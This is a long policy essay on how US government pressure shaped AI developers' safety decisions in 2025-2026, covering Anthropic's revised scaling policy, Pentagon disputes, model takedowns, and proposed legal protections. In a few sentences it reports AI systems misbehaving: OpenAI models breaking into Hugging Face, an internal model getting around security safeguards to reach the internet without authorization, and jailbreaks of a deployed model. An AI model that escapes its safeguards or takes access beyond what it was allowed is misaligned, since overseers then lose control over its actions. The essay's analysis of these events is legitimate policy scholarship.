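Anthropic's original policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards ready, which it called an AI Safety Level. The third level, ASL-3, covers models that could help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. It requires classifiers, limits on who can be exempt from them, and protection against theft of the model's weights. If a model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards were designed for, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original text quoted by PC Gamer.

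The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards whenever another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

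| | Before February 24, 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or deployment unless safeguards keep risk acceptable | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Existing safeguards (ASL-3) | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by hostile states | Required at a higher capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Duties begin when a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Duties begin when a model can compress two years of progress into one |
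| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months, plus a list of safety goals |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delaying development if it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It also commits Anthropic to a delay if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Neither commitment applies if three companies are a few months apart and one has weak safeguards. The leading developers are usually about that close together, so the new policy will rarely require a delay.

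Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its starting position on future safeguards. It used to begin with strong ones and could weaken them if competitors did not keep up. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. It did not remove any protection already in use.

### Did the ultimatum cause the change?

Anthropic mainly blamed competition. It argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had spoken of "commercial pressure" in a podcast interview.

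Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons when it announced the policy. One was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high, and by the time such a trial ends, the company has a stronger model.

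A second reason was that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. The think tank RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The third reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but this had not happened.

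The drafting history suggests that the ultimatum is unlikely to have caused the change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, says he began pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before Hegseth's threat and five months before Anthropic signed its Pentagon agreement. Anthropic's board had to approve the policy, and the company published its first risk report and list of goals with it. Anthropic could not have prepared all this in the hours after the meeting.

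The change also gave the Pentagon nothing it had asked for. Hegseth's demands concerned Anthropic's usage terms, while the scaling policy covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the usage policy. Two days later, in Tech Policy Press' summary, Anthropic said it "would not budge" on the Pentagon's demands. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, by Duffy and Eadicicco, also cites an unnamed source who said the two matters were unrelated. This is weaker evidence, because a source close to the company would have had good reason to say so.

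Pentagon pressure began before the ultimatum. In January, Semafor reported on a Pentagon strategy that called for models "free from usage policy constraints" and put speed ahead of "the risks of imperfect alignment". No document or witness has supported the suspicion that Anthropic chose its publication date with the dispute in mind, perhaps hoping that the bigger story would draw attention away from the policy.

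Anthropic said the broader political climate contributed to the change in its safety rules. It described a government that had declined to regulate its competitors, not one that had threatened Anthropic. If a company writes its safety rules on the assumption that regulation will follow, a government can weaken those rules by not regulating, without contacting the company.

### How critics read version 3

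Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now considered developers' safety commitments worthless. He expected other companies to ask why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

Williams and Freund were critical at first and became more positive, but they still thought that dropping the promise to pause training made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A company loses money when it stops training, so a pause would have shown governments that it took the danger seriously. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable, along with reasons for going ahead, would not have the same effect.

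Some people had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to one it would abandon under pressure. The old policy also gave the company a reason to underestimate its models' capabilities, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have halted its business. Removing that penalty should make the risk reports more candid, but this is hard to verify because Anthropic sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out important information.

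A company that can rewrite its safety policy at will can also avoid the policy's requirements by changing them. By May 26, about three months after version 3.0, Anthropic had issued three more versions of its policy. Frequent revision is reasonable in a field that changes this quickly, but it makes the current policy a poor guide to what the company will do in a year.

Anthropic's written policy had not fully determined its behavior. Version 3.0 of the policy left out hacking, which earlier versions had listed only as an ability under assessment. Six weeks later, the company still withheld Mythos from the public because of the model's hacking ability.

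### Similar changes at OpenAI and Google

Anthropic broadened its exception for competitors in October 2024, and its two largest American rivals adopted similar conditions over the next six months. In February 2025, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework to describe some safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised that April, lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the adjustment and confirm that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

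Neither company was in a public fight with the Pentagon at the time. Their revisions support Anthropic's claim that competition drove the change, and they make the ultimatum look even less important. Politics may still have played a part, because both revisions came within three months of Trump's return to office, when he revoked Biden's AI order and made clear that he wanted fewer rules.

Google made a more obviously political change the same week it revised its framework. It removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. Google had adopted the pledge after employees protested over Project Maven, and removing it cleared the way for the classified agreement of April 2026. Google's executives cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. The removal fitted the new administration's priorities,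 but there is no public evidence that officials asked for it.

Some of the changes tightened the rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tests for and extended its framework to models that might resist human control. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework in April. The two companies moved in opposite directions on such similar risks, which suggests that Washington was not dictating these policies.

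### Are researchers afraid to speak?

The best evidence of fear is the warning from 38 employees of major AI companies to the court in the California case. When Judge Lin suspended the government's measures in March, she included the threat to open debate about AI risk among the harms to the public.

This is not a finding that anyone stopped speaking. The legal test concerns the likely effect on an ordinary person, so Anthropic did not have to name a researcher who canceled a talk. The employees were also predicting the effect of events that were only days or weeks old. They spoke publicly themselves, although people who were more frightened would not have signed.

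By summer, public warnings had become more common. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI employee Leo Gao compared the coming growth in AI abilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

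The signatories did this after the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic and the Commerce Department had taken two of the company's models offline, which is hard to reconcile with a general fear of discussing risk. But they were asking the government for help, not accusing it of anything. An engineer might willingly sign the letter and still hesitate to reveal that the Pentagon had demanded the removal of a safeguard. Lin's case was about that kind of criticism, directed at how a particular agency wanted to use AI, and the letter provides little evidence of whether such criticism has declined.

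A company's own rules can't fully protect employees who want to speak out. Anthropic promises in its policy not to impose contract terms that discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public. This protects them from the company, but it doesn't stop an official from punishing the company for what they say.

Anthropic has continued to publish risk reports, the first in February and another in August. Its policy allows it to remove material to comply with export controls, national security restrictions or contracts. Since June it has also promised to show officials its threat reports before publication, which gives them a chance to object. There is no public sign that they have used this chance to suppress a finding.

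### Lobbying, donations and negotiators

Anthropic's spending on federal lobbying rose during the conflict, from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to an average of more than $900,000 a quarter over the rest of the year. Its dispute with the White House may explain part of the rise, but its revenue was also growing extremely fast, and larger companies lobby more.

By the time of the ultimatum, Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The choice of recipient is more informative than the amount, because a company trying to placate the White House would have been unlikely to fund a campaign for the rules that had angered Sacks.

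Anthropic was more accommodating about who represented it. Brown, not Amodei, led the talks that brought Mythos 5 back in June, and people familiar with the talks thought this helped. Political pressure plausibly influenced the company's conduct here, but the change of negotiator did not alter its safeguards. Anthropic did not choose all its representatives to please Republicans, since it named Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who had worked in the Obama White House, as its first chief global affairs officer.

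In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had always argued for well-considered regulation, "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". In November he asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent evaluators inside AI companies, and a power to block models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. State laws had started the quarrel with the White House in 2025, and Anthropic was now asking for more on this subject than it had then.

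### The November 2026 delay

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November until at least January. He said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). It planned to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

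Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. Amodei (2026) also announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

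Version 3.0 of the scaling policy would not have required any of this, since Anthropic had close competitors. Anthropic therefore became more cautious in practice after loosening its written promise. In February the company had said that pausing alone would help nobody. According to Quartz (2026), it still argued in June that a credible slowdown needed several leading developers in several countries, with a way to check that each had stopped.

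Amodei said this was because AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Amodei still considered stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A six-week delay fit that view because it was long enough to put Anthropic at some disadvantage but too short to keep it from competing.

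Outside forecasters expected the delay to have little effect. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). The estimate is much shorter than six weeks, probably in part because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and competitors are still training their own models. Lifland called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China.

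Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was harsher about the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared the industry to a car speeding through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, and now judged that Amodei was offering to slow to 85. Even if six more generations of models were each delayed by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks.

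These criticisms concern how much the decisions will reduce risk, so they don't weaken the evidence that Anthropic could still make a costly safety decision by itself. Neither Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, nor ABC News reported that officials had asked for the delay or reacted to it. Anthropic also had less to fear from the Pentagon than its competitors did, since it had already lost the Pentagon's business.

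Politics may still have influenced the decision in the other direction. In June the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline because of a hole in its safeguards, and it kept the power to do so again. That gave Anthropic a commercial reason to hold back new models until its filters improved. Lotz also noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing, so a company might have wanted to appear responsible before new rules arrived. Both explanations are plausible, but no direct evidence supports either.

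OpenAI appears to have slowed its training simply because of its models' security failures. It paused training after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

### How independent are the government's testers?

Officials depend largely on CAISI to judge whether a company's safety decision is sound. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is in the Commerce Department, so its director ultimately answers to the commerce secretary. The secretary also signs export-control letters and negotiates with the companies.

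The center's purpose has already changed with the government. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office, and later joined Anthropic. In June, Lutnick renamed the institute and accused his predecessors of using national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. A month later, in his AI Action Plan, Trump directed it to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The center was therefore following a political instruction when it counted Chinese government narratives in DeepSeek's answers that September, though its tests of hijacking and jailbreaks addressed ordinary security questions.

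In the disputes of 2026, the testers' work often came after the political decision or had an unclear place in it:

- With GPT-5.6, CAISI carried out two more weeks of tests after the White House had already asked for a limited release.
- With Fable 5, the Commerce Department issued its order within about a day of hearing about the jailbreak. Kessler later pointed to CAISI, but the government has not published an assessment from before the order.
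- With DeepSeek, several governments and US states had imposed restrictions months before CAISI published its comparison. The order to US civilian agencies came ten months after it.

Testing after a decision is sometimes justified. Officials may have to act on a dangerous model before anybody can study it properly, and they can use later tests to decide when to lift a restriction. But the testers then know what their superiors have already decided. Publishing the date and results of each test would let outsiders see whether officials based a decision on the findings or only used them to defend it afterwards.

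CAISI reportedly praised Fable's safeguards even though its own department had treated the original ones as inadequate, which is evidence of its independence. However, the report of this praise comes from the company CAISI had tested, and CAISI depends on such companies as well as on its department. Since June, Anthropic has promised government testers computing power and help from its staff, which makes better tests possible but gives the testers a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

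### Observed changes and their causes

The table covers changes across all the cases. The ratings measure how strongly the evidence links each change to government pressure, not whether the change was good for safety.

| Kind of decision | Observed change | Evidence that government pressure caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted the Pentagon's lawful-use terms | Strong for the Pentagon's demand. Weak for Anthropic's exclusion, since xAI agreed before it |
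| Limits on use | Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon's business | Pressure failed to change the limits |
| Safeguards and training | Anthropic added a stricter classifier to Fable 5 | Strong: it built the classifier with the government while the model was offline |
| Safeguards and training | X stopped Grok from undressing people in photos | Moderate: several governments acted in the same week |
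| Safeguards and training | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause | Weak for the ultimatum. Moderate for the political climate, which the company cited |
| Safeguards and training | Anthropic delayed training its next model | None beyond plausible motives |
| Release and access | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline | Conclusive: a binding order |
| Release and access | OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies | Strong: OpenAI said the government had asked |
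| Release and access | Anthropic paused general release of new frontier models | Weak: the June order gave it a motive |
| Disclosure and advocacy | Anthropic softened its tone in late 2025 and sent Brown to the June talks | Moderate: both fit an effort to repair relations |
| Disclosure and advocacy | Employees and executives called more openly for a slowdown | Evidence against a general chill, but not against fear of criticizing officials |

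## Who should decide, and how independence could be protected

Governments changed some of the companies' safety decisions in 2025 and 2026 and failed to change others. Whether they should have had that influence depends on who should set the limits on a powerful model. People involved in the disputes have argued for elected officials, the developers, and legislatures that bind both with fixed rules.

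Two hypothetical cases show where these views differ:

- Three hundred small drones approach a US military base too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The commander wants a model to choose targets and fire interceptors by itself, which would be lawful. The developer refuses because its usage policy rules out weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. As Amodei described it, Anthropic's weapons exception would apparently have applied here.
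- An official at a domestic agency tells a developer to switch off a filter that stops its model from matching anonymous social media accounts to real people. The official says the agency's lawyers have approved the work but will not put their reasoning in writing.

### The case for elected officials

When Hegseth announced the exclusion, he insisted that Trump, not technology executives, would control the military's operational decisions, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. Neither voters nor Congress can remove Amodei, but voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off his funding.

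The limits a company sets also need not be humane. A developer whose executives sympathized with an ally's enemy could write a clause against helping to defend that ally. Anyone who thinks Anthropic was entitled to set its two limits has to explain why another company would not be entitled to set this one.

In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz separately assess the June memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, supports its emphasis on a human chain of command from the American people through the president to the soldier, in which a commander answers for how the military uses AI. Experts from both parties have argued for this for years. But Horowitz warns that it works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks, and he questions whether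 anyone trusts this White House to do so.

This view works well for the drone attack. The commander can see the attack and will be accountable for the result, while the developer wrote its rule months earlier without knowing about the attack or its result.

The argument is weak in the filter case. Nobody elected the official, the public will probably never hear of the demand, and the agency is judging the legality of its own conduct. Officials get their democratic authority from laws and from decisions that voters can see and punish, so an unexplained phone call has much less of that authority. The argument therefore supports the Pentagon's open complaint about contract terms better than it supports the White House's informal requests about Mythos and GPT-5.6.

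### The case for letting developers refuse

If a developer declines to sell to the government, officials can still buy another model, train their own or ask Congress for the power to compel a sale.

There is also a reason to let AI developers refuse some government uses of their models. A government that wanted to watch its whole population used to need thousands of analysts and clerks, some of whom might have objected, resigned or told a reporter. If a model does their work instead, its developer may be one of the few parties left who can object.

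When a government punishes a company for refusing its demands, other companies are affected too. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that blacklisting Anthropic would show other companies what the government was willing to do to force their compliance. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* reports that OpenAI and Google researchers who backed Anthropic in court stressed the danger of deploying AI faster than the legal and ethical rules for it develop. If they are right, the limits developers set on their AI matter most before those rules are in place.

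This view works well for the filter. If the developer can safely refuse, the agency has to find another supplier, get a court order or explain itself to Congress. The last two would expose its legal reasoning to outsiders.

The official might threaten to use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth did. Rozenshtein (2026) concluded in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the law's reach depends on what the government demands, and that its ambiguities help both sides. Ordering a company to deliver an existing product without a contractual limit is closer to the law's traditional use than ordering it to build a new version without a safeguard.

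Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, treated Hegseth's threat as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its safety features. They called it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. That description overstates what Hegseth asked for, because Anthropic's two limits were promises in a contract, but it would fairly describe an order to remove the filter.

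The drone attack is a much harder case for this view. The refusal does little harm if another supplier's model can run the defense, but if none can, people may die because of a company's policy. A refusal restrains the government only when the developer is hard to replace, which is also when an unelected company has the most power over a public decision.

Early notice reduces this problem but does not remove it. A developer that states its limits before the sale, rather than first objecting during a war, gives the military time to find another system. Even so, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove limits that had been in its terms for about two years.

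### The case for fixed rules

Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, argued that the June memorandum left open the main question of the Anthropic dispute, which is who should draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable uses. The developer, the executive branch (through its own reading of "lawful"), the courts or Congress could draw it. He thinks Congress should, since it can turn a policy against unlawful domestic surveillance into a legal guarantee.

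*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defense think tank RUSI, applies similar reasoning to the release of models. Hurel accepts that some models deserve security attention, but she objects that a few people at companies and in Washington decide who gets access, without published criteria or any recourse for those they shut out. A company's private list of trusted customers has this fault as much as a classified government threshold does.

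Congress started work on military AI legislation in 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate bills and the two chambers' versions of the annual defense bill. The Senate's version of the defense bill prohibits the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons, certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The prohibitions on surveillance and autonomous weapons largely overlap with Anthropic's exceptions.

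Senator Elissa Slotkin had proposed the same three prohibitions, but her bill let the defense secretary waive the weapons prohibition in extraordinary circumstances if the system made no more errors than a trained person. The Senate version has no such waiver. The looser House version would make the Pentagon update its directive on autonomous weapons and set up a program for reporting AI incidents. Negotiators from both chambers write the final bill, which usually passes in December or January.

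If the Senate's prohibitions had been law in January 2026, Anthropic could have accepted "all lawful purposes" while compromising its principles much less. How much less would depend on whether the surveillance ban covered data that agencies buy, which was Amodei's main example.

Legislators could also resolve the drone case differently from Anthropic. The Senate text requires that a commander or operator be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" a weapon's use of force. An officer who switches on the base's defenses and can stop them at any moment might meet this requirement without approving each shot. If the rule proved too loose or too strict, voters would know that legislators were responsible.

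But the bills do not specify how much time or information a person needs to supervise a strike meaningfully. The Pentagon's AI chief stated in a sworn declaration that Grok had contributed to work on Maven that helped the military strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours of the Iran war, an average of about one target every three minutes. An officer could formally supervise strikes at that pace while checking almost nothing.

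A statute could require the government to make a written demand and get a judge's approval before a developer has to remove the filter. It could also order developers to remove such filters, leaving them to comply or give up the business. Fixed rules make government power more predictable and easier to challenge, but how much protection they give depends on the majority that writes them.

The three views are easier to reconcile if each covers a different decision. Legislatures should settle what the government may do with AI. A developer should be free to decline work that the law permits, as long as it discloses its limits before the sale. The government should be free to buy elsewhere, but it should not damage the developer's other business because the developer refused. The main exception is a developer that is the only available supplier in a war. Congress could reasonably require it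 to keep supplying its existing product under the agreed terms during a transition, which is roughly what Amodei offered.

### Were company safety decisions ever independent?

One objection is that developers never had any independence to protect, because they make safety decisions to suit their business. RUSI traces restricted releases back to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages. Since then, talk of dangerous models has served both to raise investors' expectations and to express real concern. Cooperating with officials can also be good for business, because a company that the government treats as a trusted partner gains an advantage over its competitors. Anthropic blamed competition when it dropped its promise to pause training.

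The objection that executives are not neutral judges of risk is correct, but officials are not neutral either. In the Mythos dispute, the White House reportedly worried about slow service for the government as well as misuse.

A separate decision-maker can be a useful check even if it is self-interested, as long as its interests differ from the government's. For example, a developer earns little by helping with mass surveillance and may lose customers and staff, so it has reasons to resist an official who wants too much. But when both sides want to move quickly, perhaps to stay ahead of China, neither has much reason to object to an unsafe release. Protecting a chief executive's freedom to decide would not help in that case, so it would be more useful to protect the tests, records and procedures that let somebody else catch a bad decision.

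### Six possible protections

The table lists six protections, the case that each would have affected most, and the nearest law, bill or rule in early December 2026.

| Protection | Case it would have affected most | Nearest law, bill or rule |
|---|---|---|
| A release law with published criteria, reasons and appeal | The shutdown of Fable 5 | The federal review of new models is voluntary; Amodei asked Congress for a blocking power in November |
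| The same duties for every developer | The Pentagon's adoption of Grok while it excluded Claude | A Senate bill on reporting by large AI contractors |
| Testing by outside bodies | The disagreement over Amazon's jailbreak | Audits under the voluntary commitment of September |
| Contract terms that preserve safety updates | Models that run in the developer's cloud, such as OpenAI's | The June memorandum, which points the other way |
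| Limits on supply chain powers | The two designations of Anthropic | An amendment that a House committee rejected in March |
| Company rules that shield safety staff | Employees' fear of speaking out | California's SB 53, and a Senate bill on military AI |

#### A release law

A release law would let the government suspend a model that failed a published test, but officials would have to give written reasons and defend them on appeal. If emergency orders lapsed after seven days unless officials showed a judge their evidence, the Commerce Department would have had until June 19 to explain why a jailbroken Fable 5 was more dangerous than GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. The White House would have had to name the test that justified limiting GPT-5.6's launch to about 20 companies.

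According to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), the June executive order asks agencies only to design a voluntary framework. RUSI questions whether its 30 days of early access are the minimum a security review needs or simply what could be negotiated. Hurel also asks whether the access covers only the ability under review, and whether a developer can revoke it. A statute could settle both points in public.

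The law could fail in several ways. Thresholds can become outdated within months, and an agency could put its real reasons in a classified annex. A judge might defer to the executive on security, as the D.C. Circuit did. If the tests were expensive, the law could become the licensing system that Sacks warned about. Chatham House adds that restricting a model just before release does not slow development. The developer would still have the model and could use it to build the next one.

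#### The same duties for every developer

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. The bill would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to report who has access to their model weights, any sabotage or theft, and cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted without prompting. They would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as stolen weights, and seven days to report serious flaws or worrying behavior. Every 90 days, each company would have to certify that its information was still accurate.

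Such reports would have given the Pentagon comparable evidence about Grok and Claude in early 2026. Officials could still have preferred Grok, but would have found it harder to call Anthropic the greater risk without explaining why.

The bill relies on companies to report their own flaws, which could penalize the careful ones. A developer that searches hard and reports 12 flaws may look worse than one that barely searches and reports none. The bill also leaves the Pentagon to decide what to do with the reports, so an unfriendly official could treat the same flaw as routine at one company and alarming at another. Common reporting duties would work better if the same rules about consequences applied to every company.

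#### Testing by outside bodies

An independent tester could have settled much of the argument over Fable by trying Amazon's method on a task that only Mythos-class models can do. The test might have taken only days, and neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department would have controlled the result.

Outside testers need access, and they usually get it from the company they are judging. RUSI found no shared understanding of how much access is enough, and observed that some evaluators have begun to align their work with national security agencies. A tester that depends on a company for access and on a ministry for contracts or clearances is not independent of either. Funding testers through a levy on all large developers and giving them a legal right of access would reduce both kinds of dependence.

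#### Contract terms that preserve safety updates

The June memorandum requires government approval for material changes to an AI system, with no exception for urgent fixes. A contract could add one, for example by letting the developer notify a named duty officer of a new filter and switch it on 24 hours later unless the officer objected in writing. The Pentagon would keep its veto, but the officer who used it would have to take responsibility for leaving a known flaw unfixed.

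The Banks-Gillibrand bill would help only in part, because it would require developers to report serious flaws but would not give them permission to fix those flaws. A developer could also abuse the contract term by presenting a new limit on lawful use as a safety update, so the contract would have to define an update narrowly, for instance as a fix for a documented jailbreak. The term would not have saved Anthropic's contract, since the two sides disagreed about permitted uses, not updates.

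#### Limits on supply chain powers

In March, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, tried to amend the Defense Production Act to ban retaliation. According to his office's *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute* (2026), the ban would have protected developers that limit deployment of their high-risk technology to reduce risks to US citizens. The House Financial Services Committee rejected the amendment 25 to 16, as Nextgov reported in *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

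That wording fits Anthropic's surveillance limit better than its weapons limit, because autonomous weapons used abroad would mostly endanger foreigners. The amendment might still have covered the weapons limit, given Amodei's argument that such weapons would also endanger American troops. Agencies could also still have claimed that they had simply lost trust in a supplier.

The September ruling for the Pentagon led to more calls for limits. Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former US officials warned that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026).

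Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that Congress designed these powers to keep out foreign adversaries, not to punish American companies for their safeguards. But exempting American companies completely would go too far, because a foreign intelligence service could place an agent at a US developer, and the Pentagon would then need to act fast. Limiting the powers by conduct would be safer than limiting them by nationality. The law could require evidence of concealment, foreign control or intent to cause harm, and state that an openly disclosed contract term does not count as such evidence. Under that rule, the Pentagon would have had very little evidence against Anthropic.

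Such a rule would have spared Anthropic the formal designations and their effect on other contractors, but not the loss of its own contract, because the rule would not make the Pentagon buy Claude.

#### Company rules that shield safety staff

A company can give its safety staff some protection from its own executives. In 2025, for example, OpenAI made an agreement with Delaware's attorney general under which a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt a model's release. Such a committee could also require a written record whenever an official asked the company to remove a safeguard, which would make such demands harder to hide.

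SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Senator Adam Schiff's bill on military AI would also protect whistleblowers, according to Gizmodo.

These rules would probably have made the least difference in the documented cases. There is no public sign that an executive overruled safety staff because an official asked. Governments pressured whole companies, which such rules cannot protect. A board under enough pressure could also replace the members of a safety committee.

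### How the European Union differs

The European Union regulates developers through a general law, the AI Act. Its AI Office can demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the classified threshold in the American review. The European Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and must do so under the same articles whether the developer is Anthropic, OpenAI or the French company Mistral.

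Italy's data protection authority showed how general law can work when it applied the same privacy rules to OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both knew which law they had to satisfy, and the outcomes differed mainly because the companies responded differently.

A regulator's published powers do not guarantee good testing. The EU's code of practice asks AI developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but does not define the term. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. CAISI, which relies on voluntary agreements, has gained access more easily, partly because it cannot impose fines.

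The AI Act would not have decided Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, because it excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Constantin pointed out that a European developer that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract, with "no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to". A company that loses government business can challenge the decision under general procurement law, but EU governments can exempt some defense purchases from that law to protect essential security interests. European developers are therefore less likely to be given a formal label like Anthropic's, but they have no special right to refuse military work.

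European law also cannot keep an American model online when the US government orders it taken offline, as the EU learned in June. Some customers may look to a supplier's promises for protection. Microsoft has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend cloud services in Europe, but Anthropic did not challenge the June order in court.
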